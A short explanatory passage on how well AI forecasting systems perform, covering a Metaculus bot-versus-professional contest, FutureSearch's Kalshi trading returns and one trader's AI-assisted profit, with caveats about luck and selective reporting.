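Metaculus also runs a contest between bots and professional forecasters in which the bots can't see the professionals' answers. In early 2026, the combined forecast of the best bots scored 1.25 points below that of ten professionals on 99 questions (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), compared with 20 points below in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals still individually scored higher than every bot. The winning bot combined several news searches with commercial language models, and its developer didn't mention any training on outcomes or prices when describing it.

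Real trading avoids the assumptions of a simulation because the trader pays actual prices and fees. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch had made 6% since June on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio by betting where its AI system disagreed with the market. That is about $6,000 in roughly three months, and luck is hard to rule out without a record of the individual bets.

Theo Summer, a cofounder of the forecasting startup Preseen, made a much larger gain, turning $35 into about $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) says Summer used AI tools, so the profit doesn't show what a model would have earned by itself. The return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, and traders who lost money with similar tools are much less likely to appear in the news.
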